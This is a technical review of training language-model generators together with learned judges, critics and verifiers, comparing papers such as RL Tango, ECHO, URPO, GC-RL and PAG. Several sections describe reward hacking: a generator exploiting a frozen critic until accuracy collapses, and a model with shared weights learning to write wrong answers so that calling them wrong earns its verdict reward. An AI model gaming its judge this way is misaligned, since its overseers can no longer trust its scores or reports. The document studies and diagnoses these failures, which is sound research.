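A judge learns from the mistakes its generator makes while the judge is being trained. Suppose many early versions of the list function start the search from 0, which gives the wrong answer when every number is negative, and the judge learns to look for that fault. The generator then learns to start from the first element, but its function still crashes on an empty list. If the judge has rarely seen this error, it may approve the code or keep warning about negative numbers.

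The amount of harm a fixed judge does depends on its role in training. If it only writes advice, outdated advice wastes revisions and can mislead the generator. If its scores also reward the generator, training will tend to produce answers that the judge overrates, and a fixed judge never learns to score them lower. Joint training is meant to prevent both problems by updating the judge on the generator's latest answers. The judge may also benefit, because an improving generator gives it new kinds of errors to learn from.

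### How a generator's errors change

*No More Stale Feedback* looks for this change in agents, models that complete a task through a series of actions. Its system, ECHO, trains them in four simulated environments: WebShop (buying a product that fits a request), ALFWorld (household tasks), SciWorld (science experiments) and DeepSearch (answering questions by searching). The researchers ran saved copies of the generator from early, middle and late training on the same test tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the cause of each failure, and the researchers plotted the descriptions so that similar ones appeared close together.

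On WebShop and DeepSearch, the main clusters of failures moved clearly from phase to phase. They also moved on ALFWorld and SciWorld, but some errors persisted throughout. The plots don't measure the size of the change. Part of it may come from a change in which tasks the generator fails, since a better generator fails mainly on harder ones, but a critic would have to deal with that change too.

ECHO's critiques became more specific as its critic trained alongside the generator. On WebShop, general guidance fell from 62 to 9 per cent of critiques, while critiques that identified a precise error rose from 13 to 42 per cent. A frozen critic's advice might also have become more specific, since it too reads each new failure before commenting, but the researchers classified only the critiques of the critic in training.

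### A verifier that marks every step

*RL Tango* (2025) describes a system for mathematics, Tango, in which the judge supplies part of the generator's reward. The generator is a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics. The judge, called a verifier, is a general model of the same size that starts out weaker at mathematics. Training repeats this cycle:

1. The generator writes five solutions to each question and divides each solution into steps.
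2. The verifier marks every step correct or incorrect, then gives a verdict on the whole solution.
3. The generator's weights change in response to both the answer key and the verifier's marks.
4. After three such updates, the verifier gets one of its own. It assesses a new solution five times and earns 1 for each final verdict that matches the answer key, plus a smaller reward for following the required format.

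Nobody labels the individual steps, so the verifier's marks improve only if careful checking of steps leads to better verdicts.

For the generator, a step marked correct earns 1/*K* and a step marked incorrect earns −1/*K*, where *K* is the number of steps in the solution. The trainers standardise these rewards across all the solutions to a question. The advantage for a word at position *t* combines the result from the answer key with the sum for the current and later steps:

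$$A_t = (1-\alpha)\,A_{\mathrm{answer}} + \alpha \sum_{k:\,I(k)\ge t} \frac{r_k - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Here *r_k* is the reward for step *k*, *I(k)* is the position where that step ends, and α sets the verifier's share. Suppose the generator writes two solutions of four steps each. One is right, and the verifier approves every step. The other is wrong, and the verifier rejects its last two steps. With α = 0.1, the advantages are:

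| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all steps approved | +1.13 | +1.07 | +1.02 | +0.96 |
| Wrong, steps 3 and 4 rejected | −1.13 | −1.19 | −1.25 | −1.07 |

The answer key alone would give every word +1 or −1. The verifier penalizes step 3 more heavily, where it found the first error.

In long solutions, the verifier has more influence than α suggests. If all the solutions have the same number of steps, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor 1/*K*, and the sum grows with the number of steps. With 16 steps and the same pattern of marks, the verifier would contribute −1.39 at the first rejected step and the answer key −0.90. The trainers gradually reduce α to 0.001, partly to limit exploitation of the verifier. The verifier therefore matters mostly early in training, so Tango provides little evidence about whether a generator would exploit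 a verifier that kept its influence.

Early in training most solutions were wrong, and the verifier soon learned to call everything incorrect. To prevent this, the trainers weighted right and wrong solutions in its updates by the inverse square root of their frequency. If 90 per cent of solutions are wrong, each right one counts three times as much as each wrong one, which reduces the imbalance from 9:1 to 3:1.

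The table shows the generator's accuracy after 200 updates.

| Training | Five mathematics tests | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | Four other reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 25.8 | 66.6 | 3.3 | 52.8 |
| GRPO with answer key | 37.0 | 74.6 | 10.0 | 57.6 |
| GRPO with Tango | 46.1 | 81.4 | 20.0 | 61.1 |

The gain on the 500 problems of MATH-500 is better evidence than the doubled score on AIME 2025, which the researchers emphasise. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so doubling the score means six right answers instead of three. The average gains were similar with two other reinforcement learning methods. The verifier scored 43.9 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first faulty step, compared with 32.6 for a standard instruction-tuned model of the same family and size.

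These results show that a verifier's marks can help, but not that the verifier has to keep learning. *RL Tango* tests whether it does only on a toy task, in which models of 1.5 billion parameters join the last letters of a list of words. The correct result of every step is known, so the researchers could check the verifier's marks directly. When both models trained, the verifier got better at both marking steps and giving final verdicts. With a fixed generator, its progress soon levelled off, which supports the idea that a verifier benefits from a changing generator.

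With a fixed verifier, the generator made no progress for 20 updates and finished below the version trained without a verifier. The researchers attribute this to the verifier marking solutions inaccurately from the start, so the experiment tested a bad judge rather than an outdated one. Testing an outdated judge would require freezing a verifier that had already learned to mark the early solutions well.

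### Training an agent and its critic on the same attempts

ECHO updates the generator and critic together. The generator attempts a task, and the environment scores the attempt from 0 to 1. The critic reads the attempt and its score and writes eight critiques. The generator then tries the task again after each critique, and the environment scores the eight new attempts. GRPO updates the generator using these scores and the critic using a diagnostic reward. Because the critic is instructed to accept the environment's score as correct, it doesn't have to judge the attempt, so ECHO provides evidence about the critic's advice but not about its ability to judge.

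The critic's reward is the logarithmic gain described earlier, which gives extra credit for improving a good attempt. The gain is additive, so two small improvements earn the same total as one large improvement over the same range. If four second attempts score 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, a plain difference in scores would give their critiques advantages of about −1.60, 0, +0.53 and +1.07. ECHO's logarithmic gain, with its setting of η = 0.1, gives about −1.38, −0.31, +0.31 and +1.38. The critic is therefore rewarded more for finding the last small fault that prevents a perfect score.

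Replacing the curve with a plain difference lowered the final scores of the 4-billion-parameter generator by 3.3 points on WebShop and 4.3 on SciWorld. The researchers argue that the curve matters more on WebShop because agents there get closer to a perfect score, but this generator lost more on SciWorld. A 7-billion-parameter generator fit their explanation, losing 3.2 points on WebShop and 2.0 on SciWorld.

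The next table shows the 4-billion-parameter generator's scores in all four environments.

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a critic | 82.37 | 87.50 | 79.14 | 33.25 |
| ECHO with a frozen critic | 83.60 | 85.75 | 68.58 | 40.25 |
| ECHO | 90.03 | 91.25 | 82.88 | 47.25 |

On average, ECHO scored 7.3 points higher than GRPO, and the version with the frozen critic scored 1 point lower than GRPO. Results were similar with 7 billion parameters, with averages of 74.1 for GRPO, 73.0 with a frozen critic and 79.0 for ECHO. At both sizes, freezing the critic lowered scores the most on SciWorld.

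This comparison has much the same weakness as Tango's. The critic starts from the same general model as the generator, and *No More Stale Feedback* describes no separate training for it before the loop begins, so freezing it means never training it. The gap therefore combines the benefit of training a critic at all with the benefit of keeping it up to date. The best evidence that a frozen critic's advice becomes outdated comes from WebShop, where the version with the frozen critic did well early in training and then slowed.

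The trained critic's advice stayed useful. On WebShop, second attempts made with its critiques beat new attempts made without any by 5.7 points early in training and 7.3 points late in training. Some of this increase probably comes from the generator learning to follow advice. As judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro, second attempts fixed the problem named in the critique 75 per cent of the time early in training and 95 per cent late. The same comparison of attempts with a frozen critic would have shown directly whether that critic's advice lost value.

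### Three rounds on writing tasks

In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, the two models take turns training over longer periods. In each of three rounds, GRPO first trains the critic on 2,000 tasks, with TAISCORE as the reward and the generator fixed. The updated critic then gives the generator feedback on a separate set of tasks. As in the earlier comparison of rewards, DPO then trains the generator on pairs of first and revised answers, with 2,000 pairs per round. The next round starts with the updated generator.

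Kim and colleagues compared this with a single stage that used the same amount of data, training the critic on 6,000 tasks and then the generator on 6,000 pairs.

| Test | Single stage | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| WritingBench | 75.96 | 76.72 |
| HelloBench, open questions | 36.48 | 39.84 |
| HelloBench, creative | 53.78 | 54.62 |
| DeepResearch-Gym, points covered | 75.21 | 76.14 |

The differences on HelloBench are about as large as the variation between repeated outputs, or smaller. The gains on the other two tests are small but well outside that variation. Human readers saw a clearer difference. On 36 of 50 WritingBench tasks, at least two of the three students preferred the answer from the generator trained in rounds, and on five they preferred the answer from the generator trained in a single stage.

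An up-to-date critic is only one possible reason for the improvement. The later rounds also use pairs containing the updated generator's own answers, which address its remaining faults, whereas every pair in the single stage comes from the original generator. In addition, DPO penalises movement away from a reference copy, and Kim and colleagues replace this copy at the start of each round, so the generator can move further in total. Training the generator for three rounds with the first round's critic would have separated these effects from the value of retraining the critic.

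### Freezing a judge that starts out accurate

*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (Han, Hu and Liu, 2026) provides the cleanest test of a frozen judge. It trains a small generator of 105 million parameters that starts with random numbers at every position in the answer, refines them all together over many steps, and converts them into words only at the end, rather than writing one word after another.

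The critic reads a half-finished answer and predicts the probability that the final one will be correct, without writing any text. Its prediction is a smooth function of the numbers that make up the unfinished answer, so the trainers can calculate exactly how to change the generator to raise the predicted probability. They use the true result only to train the critic, not to update the generator.

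Before joint training, the critic learned from the generator's own answers and became accurate on them. On Game24, a puzzle where the player must make 24 from four given numbers, its predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with the true results. The generator solved 44.0 per cent of puzzles before Han and colleagues trained it with different versions of the critic. The "head" in the table is the small final part of the critic, which turns features from the rest of the critic into a prediction.

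| Critic | Initial correlation | Generator's best accuracy | Generator's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head updated | 0.93 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
| Whole critic updated | 0.93 | 49.7 | 49.3 |
| Frozen | 0.93 | 49.3 | 0.5 |
| Weaker features, head updated | 0.65 | 51.7 | 13.4 |
| Random starting features, head updated | 0.43 | 37.9 | 4.1 |

With the frozen critic, accuracy rose for a while and then fell almost to zero. Meanwhile, the critic's predicted probability that an answer was correct approached 1, though almost none of the answers in the same batch were correct. A judge that is very accurate on a generator's current answers can become worthless once training pushes the generator towards answers the judge wasn't trained on. Tango and ECHO don't show this, because their fixed judges had not first learned to assess the generator's work.

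This collapse may be slower or less complete with judges that write text. A generator that writes words usually learns only which of its sampled answers scored well, so it must sample an answer that the judge overrates before training can reinforce it. In this experiment, the calculation leads the generator directly to the critic's errors. The critic is also the generator's only source of reward, whereas Tango always includes the answer key and ECHO uses the environment's score. The experiment most resembles training a generator entirely on a learned judge's scores, and least resembles using a text critic only for advice.

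### Changing the criteria for an agent

A judge can also follow a generator's changing weaknesses without any change to its weights. In *When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the language model stays fixed, and a system called RuHarness changes the agent's "harness", the surrounding software that determines its instructions, tools and memory, and when it stops. The judge's standards are a rubric, a list of criteria for good behaviour.

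In each round, the agent attempts a set of tasks, and RuHarness turns faults that recur across its failures into criteria. A judge then decides whether each attempt satisfied or violated each criterion, without knowing whether the attempt succeeded. Criteria gain priority if they separate successes from failures, cover many current failures or detect new ones. A criterion becomes dormant once its fault disappears, but it can become active again if the fault returns. The ten highest-ranked criteria guide up to three proposed changes to the harness. RuHarness accepts a change only if it raises the score on separate validation tasks by more than 0.05.

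The table shows average results on five kinds of task. The "held-out" tasks played no part in the process.

| Model | Original agent, held-out | Best other method, held-out | RuHarness, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 44.2 | 49.2 | 53.7 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 24.5 | 32.7 | 38.0 |

On the tasks used to develop the harness, the lead over the best other method was smaller, at 1.7 and 2.7 points. Chen and colleagues attribute the better results on new tasks to the changing criteria. The validation test may be just as important, because it rejects changes that help only with familiar tasks, and a comparison of complete systems can't separate the two effects. The rubric also has less influence than a judge whose scores reward the generator, because it only guides what to change, and whether a change is kept depends on success on actual tasks.

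### When to update each model

The training systems follow quite different schedules.

| System | Before joint training | During joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Tango | 40 verifier updates | Three generator updates, then one verifier update |
| TAISCORE, three rounds | None | Critic on 2,000 tasks, then generator on 2,000 pairs |
| ECHO | None described | Both models after every batch |
| Han and colleagues | Critic learns from the generator's answers | One generator update, then at least two critic updates |

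Tango updates the generator more often than the judge because the generator learns more slowly. Han and colleagues instead keep the critic ahead of the generator. Every ten rounds of updates, they measure how often the critic ranks a successful answer above a failed one. If the rate is below 90 per cent, they give the critic eight extra updates before updating the generator again. Unlike a fixed ratio, this schedule adapts to the critic's measured accuracy.

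None of these papers compares different update ratios, so there is no good evidence for three to one or any other ratio. The evidence for training the judge first is better. In Tango's toy task, a verifier with inaccurate marks held the generator back from the start. In the Game24 experiment, critics that started with weaker features failed even though their heads kept learning. But the rest of each critic was frozen, so a weak critic had little chance to recover. One that could update all its weights might do better.

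ECHO suggests that the critic doesn't always need to be trained first. On ALFWorld and SciWorld, its generator performed about as well as ordinary GRPO at first and better later. The researchers interpret the early period as the time the critic took to learn to give useful advice. Updating the critic a few times beforehand might shorten this period, but they didn't try it.

Updating more of the critic doesn't necessarily improve results. On Game24, updating the whole critic gave a final accuracy of 49.3 per cent, compared with 57.5 per cent when only the head was updated. The head-only critic's training data covered the previous 512 updates, a third of the Game24 run, so it learned from answers by both older and newer versions of the generator. A judge evidently doesn't have to match the latest generator exactly, at least when the generator changes slowly.

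### Equal steps and unequal computation

Joint training usually uses more computation per generator update than training without a judge, so comparing the two at equal numbers of updates favours joint training. This objection is strongest for *RL Tango*, which compares Tango with ordinary GRPO after 200 generator updates. GRPO samples five texts per question at each update. Tango samples ten at each generator update, because every solution must also be assessed, and six at each verifier update. Including the 40 initial verifier updates, Tango samples about 2.6 times as many texts in total.

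By the same calculation, Tango samples about 960 texts for every 1,000 that GRPO samples to reach the same accuracy, so it saves little sampling. The claim that Tango trains 3.3 times as efficiently counts only generator updates, of which Tango needs 60 and GRPO 200. The sampling estimate ignores the length of the texts and the computation used for updates. Tango reaches a higher accuracy with further training, but nobody has shown what GRPO would achieve with the same extra computation.

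The objection matters much less for ECHO, which took 11 to 25 per cent longer than GRPO, depending on the environment. So little extra time is unlikely to explain a rise from 33 to 47 on DeepSearch. ECHO's comparison with RCO is less informative, because RCO trains only the critic.

Kim and colleagues come closest to an equal comparison, since their single-stage and three-round training use the same numbers of tasks and training pairs. The main RuHarness results list scores but not the compute used, and each round can require running several versions of the agent on the validation tasks.

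Han and colleagues report that their critic-based training usually needed three to five times as many calls to the generator as their method without a critic, which reached 47.4 per cent on Game24. Much of the difference comes from updating the critic, which requires 32 additional complete answers for every generator update. But extra computation can't explain why training with the frozen critic failed, because the generator was worse after that training than before it. More updates with the same critic would only have continued the process that made it worse.

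## One model that both answers and judges

Tango and ECHO train two models side by side, which means storing, running and updating both. Some researchers instead train one model for both roles and switch between the roles by changing the prompt, as WebLoop does for web pages. This saves memory, and it may also help learning, because answering and judging draw on much of the same knowledge. A model that learns why a function fails on an empty list could then reject code with that bug and avoid writing it.

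The answers sampled to train the generator can also train the judge. Bao, Yu and colleagues point out in *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training* that planted errors and answers sampled from an earlier version of the model are less suitable for this, because they differ from the mistakes the current model makes.

### From self-scoring to labelled preferences

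In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), an early version of the idea, a model wrote several answers to a prompt, scored them itself, learned to prefer the ones it had scored highly, and repeated the process. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *URPO* that judging could lag behind answering in such schemes, and that the gains levelled off. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added a third role, a meta-judge that assesses the judge's decisions. But the same model played all three roles, so if the roles shared a mistaken standard, nothing in the loop would correct it.

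Lu and colleagues keep training the judge on outside labels while its scores are in use. Their method, Unified Reward & Policy Optimization (URPO), mixes three kinds of task in one GRPO run:

- **Reasoning:** the model solves problems in mathematics and programming, and an answer key or test suite supplies the reward.
- **Preferences:** the model reads a question with several answers whose correct ranking is known, and writes a score for each.
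- **Open-ended instructions:** the model writes eight answers, then reads them together and scores them. These scores become the rewards for the answers.

The reward for a preference task is Kendall's τ, which compares the model's scores *s* with the known ranking *g* over every pair of the *N* answers:

$$\tau = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{sign}\big[(s_i-s_j)(g_i-g_j)\big]$$

The reward is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. If the true order is A, B, C and the model gives them scores of 8, 9 and 3, two pairs are right and one is wrong, so the reward is 0.33. For the first 100 updates the model gets no open-ended instructions, so it gets some practice at judging before it grades its own work.

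The table shows how different mixtures affected Qwen2.5-7B. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4o assesses how well a model follows instructions. The mathematics column is an average over several tests, and a dash means the paper's comparison doesn't include the figure.

| Training data | RewardBench (judging) | AlpacaEval | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.22 | 41.61 | 24.73 |
| Reasoning and instructions | 62.39 | – | – |
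| Preferences and instructions | 84.70 | 43.11 | 28.58 |
| Preferences and reasoning | 85.15 | 31.43 | 35.03 |
| All three | – | 44.84 | 35.66 |
| GRPO with a separate, frozen judge | 83.55 | 42.24 | 32.66 |

Without preference data, training hardly improved the model's judging. Solving problems and scoring its own answers weren't enough, at least for a model that started with little ability to judge. Lu and colleagues conclude that human preference data is probably essential at the start, although their labels come partly from other AI models.

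They also say URPO produces a better judge than the separate model it replaces, with a RewardBench score of 85.15 against 83.55. But the model that scored 85.15 was trained without open-ended instructions, so it never rewarded its own answers. The result shows that one model can learn to solve problems and rank answers in the same run, but not that grading its own work makes it a better judge. The whole improvement over the separate judge came from two of RewardBench's four categories, mostly from difficult chat comparisons, where the score rose from 63.82 to 73.68. The reasoning score fell by about two points, which would be surprising if practice at reasoning had improved the judge.

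Self-scoring did help with following instructions. Training on preferences and reasoning alone lowered the AlpacaEval score by ten points, and adding self-scored instructions more than made up for the loss. URPO also beat GRPO with the separate judge by 2.6 points on AlpacaEval and 3.0 in mathematics. With Qwen3-8B, URPO had a similar lead on AlpacaEval but none in mathematics. Because the separate judge was frozen, these comparisons can't distinguish the benefit of sharing weights from that of continuing to train the judge.

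### Critiques of freshly sampled answers

The judge needs no preference data when an answer key exists. In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a model sample several critiques of its own answer, which they call a second-order rollout. A correct answer gets a reward of 1, and a critique with a correct verdict gets 0.7. Both go into the same update.

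If the model critiqued every answer, critiques would far outnumber answers in the batch. With five answers per question and five critiques per answer, each question would produce 5 answers and 25 critiques. Most of the critiques would also be of wrong answers, because the model gets most of the training questions wrong. Yang and colleagues therefore keep one right and one wrong answer per question, chosen at random, and drop questions whose answers are all right or all wrong.

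They compared this method, GC-RL, with training on answers alone and on critiques alone. All the models had first learned the critique format from about 1,300 examples written by GPT-5. The figures are averages over five sets of mathematics problems. In the test of verdicts, half the answers are right, so guessing would score 50.

| Training | 7B: answers / verdicts | 3B: answers / verdicts | 1.5B: answers / verdicts |
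|---|---|---|---|
| Critique format only | 41.6 / – | 13.3 / – | 7.1 / – |
| Critiques alone | 48.3 / 73.8 | 21.7 / 63.4 | 13.3 / 57.0 |
| Answers alone | 56.7 / – | 40.4 / – | 31.7 / – |
| Both (GC-RL) | 59.3 / 78.6 | 43.2 / 65.6 | 33.9 / 59.6 |

This is good evidence that answering and criticising share something. Rewarding a model only for its criticism also improved its answers, and training on both at once beat training on either alone at all three model sizes. But the comparison equalises the training questions, not the computation. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that GC-RL converges more slowly and in effect uses more computation to gain accuracy, so some of its lead of two to three points may come from the extra sampling.

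Most of that lead comes from balancing right and wrong answers. When the 7-billion-parameter model criticised randomly chosen answers instead, its accuracy was 57.3 per cent, only 0.6 points higher than with training on answers alone. Its verdict accuracy fell from 78.6 to 74.9 per cent.

Sharing weights also created a way to cheat. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues had the model critique answers it had just written, but trained it only on the critiques. It seems to have learned to write wrong answers and then call everything wrong, which easily earns the verdict reward. Because the answers were left out of the update, the change in them must have come through the shared weights. Critiques of a fixed set of answers worked better in that setting, because the model couldn't make those answers easier to judge. When the model was also rewarded for right answers, critiques of newly written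 answers worked better.

Yang and colleagues also added a diagnostic reward, and report that it improved both answers and verdicts on MATH-500. The model revised each answer once after the critique. If the revision was right, the critique earned an extra 0.7 if its verdict was "wrong" and 0.1 if its verdict was "correct". As written, this formula strongly favours the verdict "wrong". Suppose revision never changes whether an answer is right. When the answer is right, a critique earns 0.8 for the true verdict (0.7 for accuracy plus 0.1 for the revision) and 0.7 for a false alarm. When the answer is wrong, it earns 0.7 for the true verdict and nothing for a false approval. The critic therefore maximises its expected reward by giving the verdict "wrong" unless the answer has at least an 87.5 per cent chance of being right.

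### Judging before revising

In *PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), the model answers a question, judges its own answer, and writes another only if it finds an error. Training uses an answer key to reward both the answers and the verdicts. A revised answer also receives a bonus if it corrects a mistake, or a penalty if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. At test time the model has no answer key and relies on its own verdict to decide whether to revise.

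Models trained with earlier methods that always asked for a second answer tended to collapse, learning to repeat their first answer with small changes. PAG did the same when Jiang and colleagues made it revise every time. With selective revision, PAG built on Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 62.2 per cent on MATH-500 with its first answers and 65.2 per cent after revision. SCoRe, an earlier method that always revises, went from 61.9 to 63.9 per cent. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers gave 61.6 per cent, so learning to judge didn't make PAG's first answers worse.

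PAG judged its own answers correctly 81.7 per cent of the time, compared with 30.3 per cent for the untrained model. This comparison exaggerates how much PAG learned about judging, because the untrained model probably often failed to give a usable verdict. It recognised 52.9 per cent of right answers and 4.4 per cent of wrong ones, whereas random verdicts would give two figures that add up to about 100. A fairer baseline is a judge that calls every answer right, which would score about 62 per cent on PAG's answers. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 90.7 per cent, compared with about 80 per cent for the same kind of baseline.

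PAG also shows how rewards can leak from one role into the other. Reinforcement learning over several turns normally credits each turn with the rewards that come after it. When Jiang and colleagues did this, the judge soon called every answer wrong. A short calculation shows why. Let *p* be the probability that the first answer is right, and suppose that revision keeps right answers right and repairs a share *m* of wrong ones. The verdict "correct" ends the exchange and earns *p* on average. The verdict "wrong" earns 1 − *p* for itself and also opens another turn, which earns *p* + (1 − *p*)*m*:

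$$(1-p) + p + (1-p)\,m = 1 + (1-p)\,m$$

This is never less than *p*, so judging an answer "wrong" brings at least as much reward as judging it correct, however good the answer is. Jiang and colleagues prevent this by crediting each turn with only its own reward.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) applies self-assessment to mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to check. DeepSeek trains a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict the score that experts gave the proof. To discourage the verifier from reaching the right score by inventing faults, its reward also depends on meta-verification, which checks whether the listed faults are real and justify the score. The generator writes a proof and then assesses it, and part of its reward depends on the accuracy of that assessment. If it can't complete a proof, it gets a higher reward for admitting the gap than for claiming success.

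### Learning to succeed without the critique

A model that revises well with a critique may still fail when it has to answer alone. In *ICRL*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to train a model to succeed without the critique. The model attempts a task and, if it fails, switches roles and writes a critique. It then starts the task again with the critique in its prompt. The critique's reward is 1 if the new attempt succeeds and the change in score otherwise. Because the critic is told that the attempt failed, it learns to give advice but not to judge whether an attempt succeeded, as in ECHO.

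The successful second attempts are valuable training data, but the model samples them from the wrong distribution. They come from *π(y|q,c)*, the probability that the model gives the answer *y* to the question *q* with the critique *c* in the prompt, rather than from *π(y|q)*, the probability that it gives that answer unaided. Training on second attempts with the critique still in the prompt mostly teaches the model to follow critiques. Deleting the critique and training on the attempt as if the model had written it unaided biases the update towards text the model would rarely produce alone.

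The standard correction is importance sampling. Any average over unaided answers equals a weighted average over answers written with the critique, provided each possible unaided answer could also occur with it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|q)}[f(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|q,c)}\left[\frac{\pi(y|q)}{\pi(y|q,c)}\,f(y)\right]$$

The weight for a whole answer is the product of one ratio for each token (a word or part of a word):

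$$w_t = \frac{\pi(y_t\,|\,q,\,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\,|\,q,\,c,\,y_{<t})}$$

Such products are impractical for long answers. If each of 200 tokens has a ratio of 0.98, the product is about 0.02, and the answer barely affects the update. Lin and colleagues therefore delete the critique from the prompt and multiply each token's part of the update by its own *w_t*, with an upper limit of 2. This is much more stable but no longer exact, because it leaves out the critique's influence on earlier tokens.

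In the list function example, the model might write `numbers[0]` with probability 0.9 after the critique "start from the first element instead", compared with 0.09 unaided. If we treat `numbers[0]` as one token, its weight is 0.09/0.9 = 0.1. The loop below it is about equally likely with or without the critique, so its tokens have weights near 1. The method therefore gives the least weight to the part of the answer that the critique changed. If the unaided probability of `numbers[0]` later rises to 0.45, its weight rises to 0.5.

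In training on ALFWorld's household tasks, the average weight began below 1 and rose steadily. Lin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model was learning the corrections. The weight would also rise if critiques influenced the model less, so the results without critiques are better evidence. In the table, the average for agent tasks covers ALFWorld, WebShop and four sets of questions that require searching. Critique-GRPO also uses critiques in training but doesn't train its critic.

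| Training | Agent tasks, 4B | Agent tasks, 8B | Mathematics, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.2 | 52.8 | 68.3 |
| Critique-GRPO | 55.9 | 56.6 | 73.3 |
| ICRL | 57.0 | 57.8 | 75.3 |

Most of the gain over GRPO comes from using critiques at all, and ICRL adds another one to two points. In a separate comparison, removing the weights lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average from 69.8 to 67.8.

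The trained 8-billion-parameter model's critiques were also useful at test time. When it revised its ALFWorld attempts using its own critiques, its success rate rose from 90.5 to 95.0 per cent. With critiques from the untrained Qwen3-32B, the rate rose to 94.5 per cent. The trained model's critiques averaged 57 tokens, compared with 527 for Qwen3-32B's. On WebShop, its success rate rose from 76.0 to 78.5 per cent with its own critiques and to 80.0 per cent with Qwen3-32B's. The comparison did not include a second attempt without a critique, so some of each gain may come from trying again.

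### A failure on code

The clearest negative result concerns SPARK (2025), a method for reasoning tasks that reuses each batch of a model's sampled answers to also train that model to say whether an answer is right, pick the better of two answers, and repair a failed one. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (Batjargal and Tomuro, 2026) adapted SPARK to programming with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B.

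They trained on 311 problems from MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and tested on 100 others and on HumanEval, a separate set of 164 problems. They froze the model's original weights and trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights about 1 per cent of the model's size. Each round began with a GRPO update based on test results. In the version with recycling, they then fine-tuned the same adapter on the extra lessons. The table compares the two versions after five rounds.

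| Measure | Before training | GRPO alone | GRPO with recycling |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, % | 79.6 | 79.6 | 77.1 |
| MBPP, held-out problems, % | 63.4 | 63.6 | 62.8 |
| MBPP, training problems, % | – | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| KL divergence from the original model | 0 | 0.0024 | 0.0822 |
| Tokens per trained solution | – | about 180 | 95 |

With recycling, the pass rate on training problems rose from 59.3 per cent in the first round to 69.6 per cent in the sixth, but accuracy on HumanEval ended lower than it started. After five rounds, the version with recycling had no advantage over the version without it, even on the training problems. Its later peak can't be compared with the run without recycling, because a server fault ended that run.

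The difference on HumanEval is only about four problems and comes from a single training run. Batjargal and Tomuro don't claim that it is significant. They put more weight on the KL divergence, which was about 34 times as large with recycling, even though that version had the stronger KL penalty. The ratio is high partly because GRPO alone barely changed the model. But the solutions also got shorter, which suggests that the extra lessons were changing how the model wrote code.

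Batjargal and Tomuro attribute the drift to using one adapter for tasks with very different outputs. The model outputs a single letter when it picks the better of two programs, but a full program when it writes code. In SPARK's original reasoning tasks, by contrast, every output resembles a chain of reasoning followed by an answer.

However, the experiment contained very little judging. The researchers dropped the right-or-wrong lessons and gave repair twenty times the weight of picking the better program. Repair did not improve. The model fixed 4 of 34 failing programs before training and 3 of 36 at the end.

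The kind of training may matter more than mixing roles. GRPO reinforces text that the model already produces, while the repair lessons trained it to imitate a program that passed the tests. When no program in the current batch passed, the model imitated MBPP's reference solution, which it might never have written itself. Imitating terse reference solutions could also explain why the model's own solutions became shorter. URPO, GC-RL, PAG and ICRL all use reinforcement learning for both roles during joint training, which may be why they avoided this problem.

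Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Think-Critique*, found a milder version of the same contrast. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to follow each step of a mathematical solution with a critique. Fine-tuning on about 5,000 examples with critiques written by GPT-5 lowered its average accuracy from 41.2 to 39.1 per cent. Reinforcement learning on both solving and critiquing then raised it to 48.4 per cent.

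Code itself is not the obstacle either. *Critique-Coder* (2025) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on a mixture of programming problems and critiques, with rewards for correct verdicts. The model scored 59.0 on LiveCodeBench, 2.4 points more than a model trained only to write programs. Training on critiques alone did worse than training on programs alone, as Yang and colleagues also found in mathematics.

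### Keeping the roles from interfering

Whether two roles help or hurt each other depends on their gradients. Let *g_a* be the gradient for answering and *g_j* the gradient for judging, with weight λ. A small update of size η along their weighted sum changes the answering objective by about

$$\eta\left(\|g_a\|^2 + \lambda\, g_a \cdot g_j\right).$$

If the product *g_a · g_j* is positive, learning to judge also improves answers, which seems to have happened in GC-RL. If it is negative, learning to judge slows progress in answering, or reverses it if λ is large enough. Batjargal and Tomuro inferred this interference from the drift but didn't measure the gradients. They also didn't give the GRPO-only version the same number of updates, so additional training could explain some of the drift.

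Reducing λ is the simplest remedy. In a shorter trial, Batjargal and Tomuro cut the weight of the extra lessons from 0.10 to 0.03 and doubled the KL penalty. The KL divergence fell from 0.094 to 0.014, and accuracy on HumanEval rose from 77.3 to 80.0 per cent. But an even lower weight of 0.02 didn't prevent the drift in the main experiment, which was longer and used more problems.

Another remedy is to compute advantages separately for each role. GC-RL puts answers and critiques into the same group. Suppose a group contains one right answer with a reward of 1, three wrong answers with rewards of 0, three right verdicts with rewards of 0.7, and one wrong verdict with a reward of 0.

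| Output | Advantage, separate groups | Advantage, one group |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +1.73 | +1.54 |
| Wrong answer | −0.58 | −0.97 |
| Right verdict | +0.58 | +0.78 |
| Wrong verdict | −1.73 | −0.97 |

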